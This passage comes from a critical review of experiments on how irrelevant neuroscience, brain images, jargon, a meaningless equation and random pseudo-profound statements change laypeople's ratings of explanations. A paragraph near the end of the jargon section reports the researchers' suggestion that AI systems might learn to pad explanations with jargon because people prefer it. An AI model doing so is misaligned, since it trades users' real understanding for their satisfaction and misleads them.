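| Neuroscience against nothing added | +0.88 | +0.48 | | |
| Social science against nothing added | | +0.18 | | |
| Neuroscience against social science | | +0.31 | +0.53 | +0.29 |
| Neuroscience against natural science | | | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| Natural science against social science | | | +0.20 | −0.07 |
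| Good against circular explanation | +0.70 | +0.80 | +0.79 | +0.54 |

Students rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience higher than those with social science or natural science filler every time. Explanations with social science filler were not rated significantly higher than those with no filler, and natural science filler was rated higher than social science filler in only one of two experiments. The prestige of a science cannot explain this pattern, because the students admired the natural sciences nearly as much as neuroscience and far more than the social sciences, yet adding a sentence about genes to an explanation did little to raise its rating.

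To check whether the neuroscience sentences were simply better than the natural science ones, the team showed the sentences on their own to another 39 students and asked whether each could appear in a textbook or journal. The neuroscience sentences scored lower, at 4.57 out of 7 compared with 5.03, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, so facts about the brain seem to them the right kind of facts for explaining thought or behaviour.

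This makes the students' mistake look more reasonable. As the researchers concede, relevance is part of the quality of an argument, and a brain area is more relevant to a mental process than the industrialisation of society is. Some of the neuroscience sentences may also have contained a little information. For the second experiment, the team cut anything that might carry explanatory power, such as a remark that certain areas of the frontal lobe were known to control attention. Explanations with neuroscience then scored 0.48 points higher than those with nothing added, down from 0.88. But the layout and the participants, among other things, had also changed, so the cuts may not have caused the drop.

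In three of the four experiments, students who did better on at least one test of analytical thinking were better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But they were about as impressed by neuroscience as everyone else, apart from one weak correlation in the second experiment. The effect of neuroscience also did not depend on whether students believed that the mind is separate from the body. Some psychologists had expected this belief to matter, on the theory that people who hold it are surprised that the brain is involved in thinking, and so find neuroscience compelling.

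### A preference for lower-level science

Neuroscience might also appeal to people because they prefer reductive explanations in general, which explain something by its smaller parts or by more fundamental processes. Chemists explain how molecules behave in terms of atoms, and neuroscientists try to explain behaviour in terms of brain cells. Many good explanations have this form, so readers have some reason to trust it, but an irrelevant sentence about the brain can have the same form without explaining the behaviour.

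Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tested this idea with findings from six fields: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Their explanations were again good or circular, with or without irrelevant language from the next more fundamental level, so an explanation in biology might include chemistry. Participants preferred explanations with this language across the sciences. The preference was somewhat stronger for psychology with added neuroscience, so neuroscience seemed to have some extra appeal of its own.

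These results seem to contradict those of Fernandez-Duque's team, in which genetics and physics did little to raise ratings of explanations in psychology. But people may want information from the next level down rather than from the most fundamental level available. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, found some support for this when they asked 82 people which methods would help scientists to investigate various phenomena. The options included analysing chemical composition, neural activity and human behaviour. People mostly chose the method of the field itself or of the field just below it, especially for psychology and neuroscience. An advantage of this experiment is that participants saw no explanations, so they could not have been influenced by useful information accidentally included in one.

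The wider preference has since become doubtful. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce it in three online experiments, although some of their materials and procedures were identical to those of 2016. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data. In a conference abstract on the same experiments, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) also report that neither politically charged topics nor participants' conservative or liberal views made a difference.

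An earlier replication also failed, according to *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, FORRT's catalogue entry on the 2016 paper. That failure is less informative because the replication also did not clearly find that people prefer good explanations to circular ones (p = .062), which was a particularly strong effect in the original. A study that cannot reliably detect a large effect tells us little about a smaller one. The three experiments by Wilson and colleagues are the more serious problem, and they leave the appeal of neuroscience in psychology better supported than the appeal of lower-level science in general.

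### The failed claim about brain images

The explanations in the 2008 study had no pictures, though people often cite it as proof that brain scans impress readers. That claim comes from another 2008 paper, *Seeing is believing*, by David McCabe and Alan Castel. They gave people short articles about brain research, some of which were fictional and used dubious reasoning. One article argued that watching television could improve mathematical ability because both activities activate the temporal lobe. Readers rated the scientific reasoning higher when an article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

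Martha Farah and Cayce Hook objected in 2013 that the image and the bar chart did not contain the same information. The bar chart showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the image showed that the activity was in similar places for television and arithmetic. Since the argument depended on television and arithmetic using the same part of the brain, the image supported it better than the chart did. Readers who found the image more persuasive may have been paying attention to the evidence.

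Later experiments found little effect of brain images. Michael et al. (2013) ran ten experiments with McCabe and Castel's materials, on nearly 2,000 people, and combined the results with the original data. On average, a brain image raised agreement with an article's conclusion by 0.07 points on a four-point scale. When Fernandez-Duque's team added a brain image to explanations that already contained a sentence of neuroscience, ratings rose by a negligible 0.05 points.

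An experiment by Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) may explain some of the disagreement. Participants who saw a version without a brain image and then one with an image rated the second about half a standard deviation higher. Those who saw the version with the image first rated the two the same. A brain image may therefore impress people mainly when they have just seen a similar text without one, which seldom happens outside a laboratory.

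Farah and Hook suggest several reasons why the claim lasted so long on so little evidence. It sounded plausible, journals may have been less willing to publish failures to confirm it, and it suited psychologists who worried that brain imaging was taking money from research on behaviour.

### The size of the effect

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 non-expert participants. Explanations with neuroscience were rated 0.25 standard deviations higher on average than those without it. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of an explanation with neuroscience would be higher than a random rating of one without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect.

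Effects varied widely around the average. The true effect in a new study of the same general kind would be expected to fall anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. After removing eight outlying studies, the researchers compared different kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| Without the eight outliers | 0.20 |
| Each person saw versions with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
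| Each person saw only one kind | 0.18 |
| One kind, rating satisfaction, quality or own understanding | 0.28 |
| One kind, rating agreement or how convincing the material was | 0.09 |

Neuroscience text had a stronger effect than brain images, and combining the two had no reliable extra effect. Experiments with mock juries gave mixed results, perhaps because evidence of a brain abnormality may lead jurors to blame a violent defendant less but also to think the defendant more likely to be violent again.

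The difference between satisfaction and agreement suggests that irrelevant neuroscience makes people feel better about an explanation without doing much to make them believe it. However, Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this pattern only after looking at the data. Also, 11 of the 18 studies of agreement were McCabe and Castel's experiment and its ten replications, which used brain images, and brain images have weak effects anyway. The other seven studies also found little effect on agreement, between −0.08 and 0.12, so the pattern probably does not come from the images alone.

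Better evidence comes from Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014), who asked people several questions about the same mock news article. It described psychological research, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience did not make the article more convincing and raised its rated quality only modestly. It raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, but those who read it were no better at spotting a flaw in the research. The researchers connected this with the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil had found when people rated how well they understood objects such as zippers and locks.

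The average of 0.25 may also be too high. Small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the published record, and only one of the four unpublished studies that Bennett and McLaughlin found had a significant effect. When a study had several neuroscience conditions, they used the strongest. Because they averaged over good and circular explanations, their meta-analysis can show how much neuroscience raises ratings in general, but not whether it makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones.

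Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) reported two studies in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The first grew out of a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 students of biology and biochemistry each rated one version of the curse of knowledge item on a scale from −2 to +2. The paper gives two different sets of averages, but in both, adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating by about half a point (from 0.83 to 0.28 in one, from 1.56 to 1.00 in the other). The circular explanation's average rating changed by only about a tenth of a point.

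These students reacted much as the experts had in 2008, although few of them can have been experts in neuroscience. The wording may be partly responsible. In the original version of this item, "because" introduces the neuroscience instead of the real reason, which follows with nothing to mark it as the reason. That could make a good explanation seem worse without improving a circular one, but there is no way to know from a single item. The results also varied a great deal from year to year, and the pattern stabilized only after about 400 students, roughly five times the number of novices in the original study.

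In the second study, 430 people with varying expertise each rated up to four explanations online, drawn from all 18 findings. The researchers had moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence so that the explanation stayed the same. Neuroscience raised the ratings of people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Väth and colleagues did not find that it raised ratings of circular explanations significantly more than ratings of good ones. This agrees with Fernandez-Duque's experiments but not with those of 2008.

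Participants also rated good explanations only modestly higher than circular ones, with averages of 0.89 and 0.20 on the scale from −3 to +3. Ratings differed about as much from one finding to another as between good and circular explanations. Some experts rated circular explanations at 2 or 3. Greater expertise did not significantly widen the gap, whereas the experts studied by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor in 2019 had rated good explanations at 1.53 and circular ones at −0.66. Only 84 of the 430 participants reported a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the online study may have had too few experts to detect a difference.

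## When jargon makes an explanation seem better, and when worse

Unlike irrelevant neuroscience, jargon can be accurate and relevant. A chemist may write "hydrolysis" because it is the precise term, but a reader who doesn't know the word cannot tell whether it adds anything. In some experiments, jargon put readers off and lowered their opinion of the author, while in others readers gave higher ratings to texts with terms they could not have understood. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out when each happens.

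### Long words and unfamiliar terms

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and 86% said yes. In his first experiment testing whether this works, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English. Some read the original, and others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either every noun, verb and adjective or every third one with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision, and he combined the two answers into a score from −7 to +7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the partly altered ones −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1. This pattern did not detectably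 depend on the quality of the original essay.

A thesaurus often supplies a word that doesn't quite fit, so the altered essays may have been clumsy. Oppenheimer therefore took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced those of nine letters or more with shorter ones. Students who read the simplified abstract rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, students who knew they were reading Descartes rated his intelligence at 6.5 after an easy translation and 5.6 after a difficult one.

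Oppenheimer attributes these results to processing fluency, or how easy a text feels to read. On his account, readers who find a text hard to read blame the author unless they can see another reason. To test this, he kept the words the same and changed the print. A hard-to-read italic font lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. A page that was faint and streaky because the printer was low on toner raised it from 4.0 to 5.0. Oppenheimer thinks these readers saw why the page was hard to read and overcorrected.

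The experiments were small, with 27 to 85 people in each, and the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. With the usual two-sided test, the statistics Oppenheimer reports for the lengthened essays, the Descartes translations and the font each give a p-value between 0.06 and 0.10, although he describes his main results as statistically reliable. Most of the replacement words were general vocabulary, not specialist terms. He points out that Stanford students could probably understand them, and that experts might think less of a text that lacked the usual terms of their field.

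In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) had 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. One version of each paragraph contained ten technical terms, and the other used simpler phrases in their place. Readers rated the technical version 4.57 and the plain one 5.27 on a seven-point scale of how easy the text was to process. People who found the text harder also resisted its message more, thought the technologies riskier and supported them less. The team estimated that jargon, by making the text harder to read and so increasing resistance, had small effects on these attitudes, raising perceived risk by 0.11 points and lowering support by 0.08, again on seven-point scales. They note that they did not measure comprehension directly, so we know how the text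 felt to readers but not how much they understood.

A second paper from the team, Shulman and colleagues' *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), reports on the same participants, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that jargon made people identify less with the science community, which lowered their interest in science and their sense of understanding it.

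In both papers, jargon had these effects even when readers could move the mouse over a term to see its definition. Hillary Shulman concluded in an Ohio State University news release that defining terms does not solve the problem. But she also said in Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020) that participants who could get the definitions chose not to. They might have reacted differently to definitions written into the sentences.

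### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics to social science, suspected that researchers in his new field were too easily impressed by mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 people online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from well-regarded journals, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. They rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

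Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence, adapted from a paper on reaction times, presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with the equation TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for. The table shows how many points higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without.

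| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the average effect of irrelevant neuroscience. The advantage came from people with degrees in the humanities, the social sciences or fields such as education. Eriksson writes in the summary that people with medical degrees did not show the effect, but there were only 16 of them, so the experiment could easily have missed it. Experience of reading research did not protect people, since the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, showed the effect at least as strongly as those who had read 10 to 100.

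Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training cannot evaluate the equation for themselves. He concedes that he did not test this explanation, and that scientists and humanities graduates differ in other ways too. The experiment used only good research, so it cannot show whether the equation would make weak research harder to tell from strong.

### Adding jargon and replacing plain words

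Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that the conflicting experiments differed in three ways. Researchers who found that jargon helped had tended to add it to poor explanations and ask how satisfying the explanations were. Researchers who found that it hurt had tended to substitute it for plain words in fairly complete explanations and ask how comprehensible they were. Any of these differences might have produced the conflict, so Cruz and Lombrozo varied all three.

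The researchers chose phenomena that few people can explain, such as the flash of light from some sweets when they break. Their circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". One jargon version lengthened this sentence by mentioning colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". Another replaced plain words with the jargon and kept the length about the same.

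A complete explanation gave the steps from cause to effect: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the material absorbs and gives off again as light. Minimal explanations gave only part of the mechanism. The researchers tested each of the three kinds of explanation in a separate experiment with about 730 people. Each participant read three explanations of different phenomena, one without jargon, one with added jargon and one with replacement jargon, and rated each from 1 to 7.

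| | Circular | Minimal | Complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction without jargon | 2.81 | 3.91 | 4.40 |
| Change with added jargon | +0.68 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Change with replacement jargon | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility without jargon | 4.25 | 4.82 | 5.23 |
| Change with added jargon | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Change with replacement jargon | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, whether the researchers added it to the text or replaced existing words with it. Extra length cannot fully explain this, because replacement jargon raised satisfaction without lengthening the text. For minimal and complete explanations, added jargon made no significant difference to satisfaction, and replacement jargon lowered it. This may be because replacement removes words that readers could understand, and a complete explanation has more of these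 than a circular one.

Jargon lowered comprehensibility in every condition except one. When it was added to circular explanations, the drop was only 0.10 points, which could be chance. Those readers still had the whole plain sentence in front of them. Cruz and Lombrozo nevertheless write in their discussion that jargon always harms comprehensibility.

Without jargon, complete explanations were 1.59 points more satisfying than circular ones. With jargon, the gap was 0.83 points. The comparison is loose because different people rated the two kinds. However, a later experiment that randomly assigned people to circular or complete explanations found that jargon narrowed the gap by about as much (0.81 points). Weisberg and colleagues reported this effect, called masking, for irrelevant neuroscience in 2008, but Fernandez-Duque and colleagues did not find it when they added the neuroscience in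 a separate sentence. Cruz and Lombrozo put their jargon inside the sentence, where it may have distracted readers from the circularity.

Most of the earlier findings fit the table. Bullock's team replaced plain phrases in informative paragraphs, and Oppenheimer replaced plain words in essays that already made sense. Replacing plain language in such texts does harm. Eriksson's result fits less well, because he added an equation to abstracts that were complete by ordinary standards and people still rated them higher. One possible reason is that he asked about the quality of the research. An abstract leaves out most of the work behind it, so readers may take an equation as a sign of further work. The sentence with the equation also came at the end, so readers could skip it and still follow the rest.

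### How jargon fills gaps

Cruz and Lombrozo think that laypeople can tell when a plainly worded explanation is missing something, but that when an explanation contains an unfamiliar technical term, they assume the term supplies what is missing. Someone who reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair" may not know what that is, but they suppose that it connects the candles to the cancer and that an expert could explain how.

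To test this, the researchers asked another 1,014 people to rate the gaps in each explanation from 1 (none) to 7 (many or large ones). Half read circular explanations and half read complete ones, and each person saw one explanation with added jargon and one without. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and again had no measurable effect on satisfaction with complete ones. It also lowered the gap ratings of circular explanations and, to a lesser extent, complete ones.

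Cruz and Lombrozo then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain in satisfaction was associated with the change in perceived gaps. In a later experiment, people rated a made-up social media post. Jargon lowered perceived gaps by 0.44 points, and each one-point drop in perceived gaps was associated with 0.65 points more satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.29 points. Once the analysis accounted for perceived gaps, the remaining effect of jargon on satisfaction was zero. In the experiment with 1,014 people, the indirect effect for circular explanations was 0.48 points and the remaining effect was 0.37, so perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of jargon's total effect.

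This analysis shares a general weakness of mediation analysis. The researchers randomly assigned jargon but not the perception of gaps, which participants reported on the same page as their satisfaction. Someone who likes an explanation for any reason may report fewer gaps in it, and the results would look much the same.

Another possibility is that the jargon gave readers some real information. Electrons are charged leptons and play a part in the candy's flash, so a reader with some physics could learn something from the supposedly circular version. Cruz and Lombrozo addressed this by rearranging the letters of the real terms for 509 new participants, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" in an explanation of food waste became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". These invented words also made circular explanations seem more satisfying and seem to have fewer gaps.

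The gain was smaller, though, at about 0.42 points (the indirect effect of 0.32 plus the remaining 0.10), roughly half the gain from real jargon in the earlier experiment. Readers may have learned something from the real terms, or some may have found the invented ones suspicious. But readers could not have learned any science from "egenacidosis", so at least part of the effect does not depend on understanding the words.

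The social media experiment, with 1,012 people, removed the helpful ordinary words that remained in some of the earlier items. The researchers replaced the whole of "base excision repair", for example, with "bensatonicity". According to Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025), the post about sweets attributed the spark to the crushing of "candy plotens". Participants rated a single post, either with or without invented jargon, and were not asked how technical it sounded, which might have drawn attention to the strange words. The posts with invented jargon were about as long as those without it, but readers still found them more satisfying and thought they had fewer gaps, by the amounts calculated above.

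The results for minimal explanations do not fit easily with the gap-filling account. The plain version for scented candles attributed the cancer to "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" without specifying any of them. The added jargon specified damage to DNA that compromises its repair, which seems to be the missing detail. Yet jargon did not make minimal explanations more satisfying. It lowered comprehensibility by 0.60 points, which may have cancelled the benefit, or readers may not have noticed a gap in the first place. Cruz and Lombrozo did not ask about gaps in that experiment, so its results cannot show which of these happened.

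### Why an expert source is not enough

Jargon's effect on satisfaction does not seem to come only from readers assuming that an expert wrote the explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon in both circular and complete explanations made people think the source had more expertise. If satisfaction depended only on this impression, jargon should have made complete explanations more satisfying, but it did not.

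This argument rules out expertise as the only cause, but expertise could still be one of several. Suppose jargon always raises an explanation's rating by suggesting expertise and always lowers it by making the explanation harder to read. In complete explanations, where added jargon lowered comprehensibility by 0.55 points, the two effects might cancel out. In circular ones, where it lowered comprehensibility by only 0.10 points, most of the benefit would remain. The results would then look much like those in the table, even if jargon didn't fill a gap.

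Replacement jargon in circular explanations helps to test this idea. It lowered comprehensibility by 0.48 points, nearly as much as added jargon did in complete explanations, but still raised satisfaction by 0.40. If both kinds of jargon had earned equal credit for expertise, their effects on satisfaction should have been about the same. Something about circular explanations therefore seems to make jargon more valuable, as the gap-filling account predicts. However, jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones, so the credit may not have been equal.

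These results also seem to contradict Oppenheimer, whose readers thought less of authors who used difficult words. But readers can tell that a long synonym is unnecessary and may see it as showing off, while few people know a simpler word for "acidogenesis". The questions also differed, since Oppenheimer mostly asked how intelligent the author was, while Cruz and Lombrozo asked how much the source knew about the topic.

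### Answering a question or writing an explanation

If people are satisfied with an explanation because they assume that its jargon fills a gap, they should be less satisfied when made to look for what is missing. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of making people look, both borrowed from research on the illusion of explanatory depth.

In the first of these experiments, 1,026 people rated an explanation, answered a question about it and then rated it again. They had to spend at least 30 seconds on the question. The answer was in the complete explanations but not in the circular ones. The question about scented candles, for example, was how dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication. In the other experiment, 512 people read four circular explanations, two of them with jargon, then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the originals again. Before and after writing,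 they also estimated how good another person would think their explanation was.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were with jargon than without it, calculated from the published results for circular explanations.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction, when people answered a question | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Satisfaction, when people wrote an explanation | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected rating of one's own explanation | 0.8 | 0.2 |

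Both tasks roughly halved jargon's effect on satisfaction. Writing did more to correct people's expectations about their own explanations. Those who had read jargon lowered their expectations, while those who had read plain circular explanations raised theirs a little.

Neither experiment had a group that only rated the same explanations twice, and second ratings might differ less whatever people do in between. The complete explanations in the first experiment are a partial check, because the question should not have exposed a gap in them. Jargon's effect on satisfaction shrank more for circular explanations (by 0.41 points) than for complete ones (by 0.16), but given the margins of error on both figures, that difference could be chance.

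The researchers then analyzed what people had written, excluding participants who had copied from the internet or an AI system, refused to answer, or mentioned having been given an explanation. This left 374 people. Only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any. Before writing, the people who kept the jargon and those whose explanations had none had expected others to rate their explanations about equally well. Afterwards, those who had used no jargon expected lower ratings than those who had kept it.

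In the last experiment, 421 new participants rated these explanations. They rated explanations that repeated the jargon their writers had read 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read no jargon. Explanations that left out the jargon their writers had read did not score significantly higher than those by people who had read none. The jargon may not be responsible for the whole difference, because people who remember a technical term may also write better explanations in other ways.

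Writers in every condition underestimated how good others would find their explanations, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that those who read jargon would overestimate it. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers tested whether the writers who expected higher ratings received them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

| What the writer had read | Correlation before writing | Correlation after writing |
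| --- | --- | --- |
| No jargon | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Jargon, which the writer kept | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Jargon, which the writer lost | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The correlation of 0.06 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so before writing, people who had read jargon they could not reproduce showed no sign of knowing which of their explanations others would like. Their estimates were somewhat better after writing. Perhaps they had based their first estimates on the impressive original and forgotten that their own version would not contain its jargon.

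This evidence is suggestive at best. All the correlations are low, and a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ratings. The difference between 0.06 and the 0.15 for people who had read no jargon could be due to chance. People's judgments of their own explanations were also compared with the opinions of other laypeople, who seem to like jargon themselves, so the results do not show whether anyone could tell how accurate their own explanation was.

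### Whether the satisfaction is a mistake

Cruz and Lombrozo call these ratings inflated because people's satisfaction exceeded their understanding, but they do not think this must be irrational. People rely on knowledge that others have. Someone who reads about base excision repair may know that they do not understand it, yet reasonably expect that biologists do. The term then serves as a placeholder for an explanation they could get from someone else. They may also infer from it that the phenomenon has an underlying cause, or that it is complicated. Lombrozo told Horizons that "in many cases, jargon can be a good cue to expertise" (a later section covers the evidence for this).

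Whether people are wrong to find a circular explanation more satisfying when it contains jargon depends on what they mean by "satisfying". If they mean that somebody evidently knows the answer, real jargon gives them some reason to think so. But they may mean that they now know why the candy flashes, which the circular explanation doesn't tell them, whether or not it mentions leptons. Participants were asked how satisfying they found the explanation, which allows both readings. Being more satisfied because of invented jargon is a mistake on either reading, since there are no experts on candy plotens, though readers had no easy way to know that.

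Jargon can also make people more willing to consult an expert before deciding whether a claim is true. Cruz and Lombrozo found this in several experiments and consider it arguably a benefit, because laypeople can seldom check a scientific explanation themselves. A year earlier, in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (2024), a conference abstract on the first three of these experiments, they had listed this effect among jargon's harms.

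If jargon encourages deference, avoiding it might make people overconfident in their judgment of science. Cruz and Lombrozo cite earlier work in which explanations without jargon gave people confidence in their own understanding. Whether that confidence is misplaced depends on how much the plain explanation taught them.

Cruz and Lombrozo acknowledge several limits of their work. They studied explanations of only five phenomena and do not claim that the results hold for all of science. They measured what people said about explanations, not what people did with them, so it is unclear whether jargon would affect a decision such as whether to buy scented candles. Their participants probably assumed that the jargon was genuine and relevant. More knowledgeable or sceptical readers might not, and could react quite differently. Cruz and Lombrozo also suspect that jargon may make up for defects other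 than circularity, such as weak evidence or an unspecified mechanism. But their minimal explanations left much of the mechanism unspecified and gained nothing from jargon, which gives some reason to doubt the suggestion about mechanisms.

Cruz and Lombrozo also discuss AI systems, although they did not test any. People may want to understand something, while an AI system may be geared towards explanations that they find engaging. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that if a system can learn from its training data that people respond well to jargon, it might start to use jargon by default. They call this a problematic misalignment, because people do not necessarily learn most from the explanations they prefer. They also expect that people would rarely watch for the difference. Jargon might even lead someone to stop looking for information too early, because the explanation no longer seems to have a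 gap.

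## Statements that sound profound or scientific but mean nothing

Cruz and Lombrozo put their invented jargon into sentences about real things, such as sweets that flash when they break. Other psychologists have left out the real things and asked people to judge sentences made up of little besides impressive words.

Researchers call such statements bullshit, which has become a technical term with two competing definitions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it by how people produce it, as talk meant to impress from someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, must have a belief about the truth in order to hide it. Another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, defined bullshit by the text itself, as something unclear that nobody can make clear. A salesman who invents a fuel consumption figure for a car produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even if the figure happens to be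 right, but not in Cohen's, because the figure is clear. A scholar who sincerely makes an argument that nobody can restate clearly produces bullshit in Cohen's sense but not in Frankfurt's.

The experiments use sentences put together from randomly chosen words. These sentences fit Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, because nobody involved cared whether they were true. They are probably bullshit in Cohen's sense too, though a random sentence may happen to make sense. This affects how we should read the results, because someone who finds a sentence profound is mistaken if it has no recoverable meaning, but may be right if it was only written without concern for the truth.

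### Random sentences on a profundity scale

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) used ten statements from two websites that generate them automatically. One site recombines words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the bestselling author of *Quantum Healing*, into sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The other recombines words from a list of New Age vocabulary.

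Participants read that the researchers were interested in "how people experience the profound" and that the statements came from "relevant websites". They thought for a moment about what each statement might mean, then rated it on a scale where 1 was "not at all profound", 2 "somewhat profound", 3 "fairly profound" and 5 "very profound". Later studies added real tweets by Chopra, chosen for their vagueness, and motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". One study also included mundane sentences such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The participants were Canadian students in Study 1 and American online workers in the others.

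| Average profundity rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random statements | 2.60 | 2.46 | 2.72 (with Chopra's tweets) | 2.29 |
| Chopra's tweets | | 2.77 | | |
| Motivational quotations | | | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Mundane sentences | | | 1.44 | |
| People in the analysis | 279 | 187 | 114 | 232 |

In Study 1, 27% of the students gave the random statements an average profundity rating above 3 out of 5, and only 18% gave them an average below 2. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that the students had largely failed to notice that the statements were bullshit. This conclusion is less secure because four of the scale's five options describe a statement as at least somewhat profound, and none describes it as making no sense. The instructions also gave students good reason to think that somebody had meant something by the statements.

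The comparisons in the later studies are better evidence. About 80% of the ratings for mundane sentences were 1, so participants were willing to use the bottom of the scale. They rated the random statements well above that, and the quotations higher still. The gap between the quotations and the random statements was 0.33 points in Study 3 (about 0.4 standard deviations) and 0.84 points in Study 4 (about 1.1 standard deviations).

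It is not clear why the gap was so much smaller in Study 3. That study mixed Chopra's tweets with the random statements. People tend to rate the tweets higher, but going by Study 2, this would have raised the average by only about 0.15 points. The mundane sentences may also have made the nonsense look deeper by comparison.

### Poor judgment or generosity

Pennycook's team mainly wanted to know what kind of person rates nonsense highly. The table shows how these ratings correlated with other measures. Each reasoning problem has a tempting wrong answer, as in the gambler's fallacy. For the measure of literal reading, participants judged whether sentences such as "A rock lives for a long time" are literally true.

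| Correlation with ratings of nonsense | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning problems solved | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Verbal intelligence | −0.37 | −0.30 | | |
| Literal reading of metaphors | 0.31 | 0.45 | | |
| Religious belief | 0.27 | 0.27 | | |
| Paranormal belief | | 0.35 | | 0.30 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | | | | 0.24 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | | | | 0.17 |

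The correlations are consistent but modest. Performance on the reasoning problems accounts for between 4% and 12% of the variation in ratings.

People who reason well might give lower ratings because they notice that the statements are empty, or because they are harder to impress in general. In signal detection terms, the first is better discrimination and the second is a stricter criterion. The original scale cannot separate the two because it contains only nonsense. Pennycook and colleagues added the quotations and mundane sentences partly for this reason.

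Some people rated the nonsense as profound partly because they rated statements generously in general. People who rated the nonsense as more profound also tended to rate the quotations as more profound, with correlations of 0.38 in Study 3 and 0.43 in Study 4. The 22 people in Study 3 who gave unusually high ratings even to the mundane sentences also rated the nonsense higher than other participants did and solved fewer of the reasoning problems.

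To measure how well each person told the quotations from the nonsense, the team subtracted their average rating for the nonsense from their average for the quotations. In Study 3, people who solved more reasoning problems had a larger difference (r = 0.23). In Study 4, which had twice as many participants, the correlation was only 0.10 and could have been chance, though it was 0.19 among people who did not know who Chopra was. Belief in conspiracy theories was unrelated to the difference. It correlated 0.17 with ratings of both the nonsense and the quotations, so conspiracy believers in this study seem to have given higher ratings to both kinds of statement. People with stronger paranormal beliefs, however, tended to have a smaller difference.

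This measure of discrimination is also flawed, because the quotations use plain words while the nonsense uses New Age buzzwords. A reader who simply dislikes New Age language would look better at detecting nonsense than one who enjoys it. Pennycook's team concede that the genuine statements should have matched the nonsense more closely.

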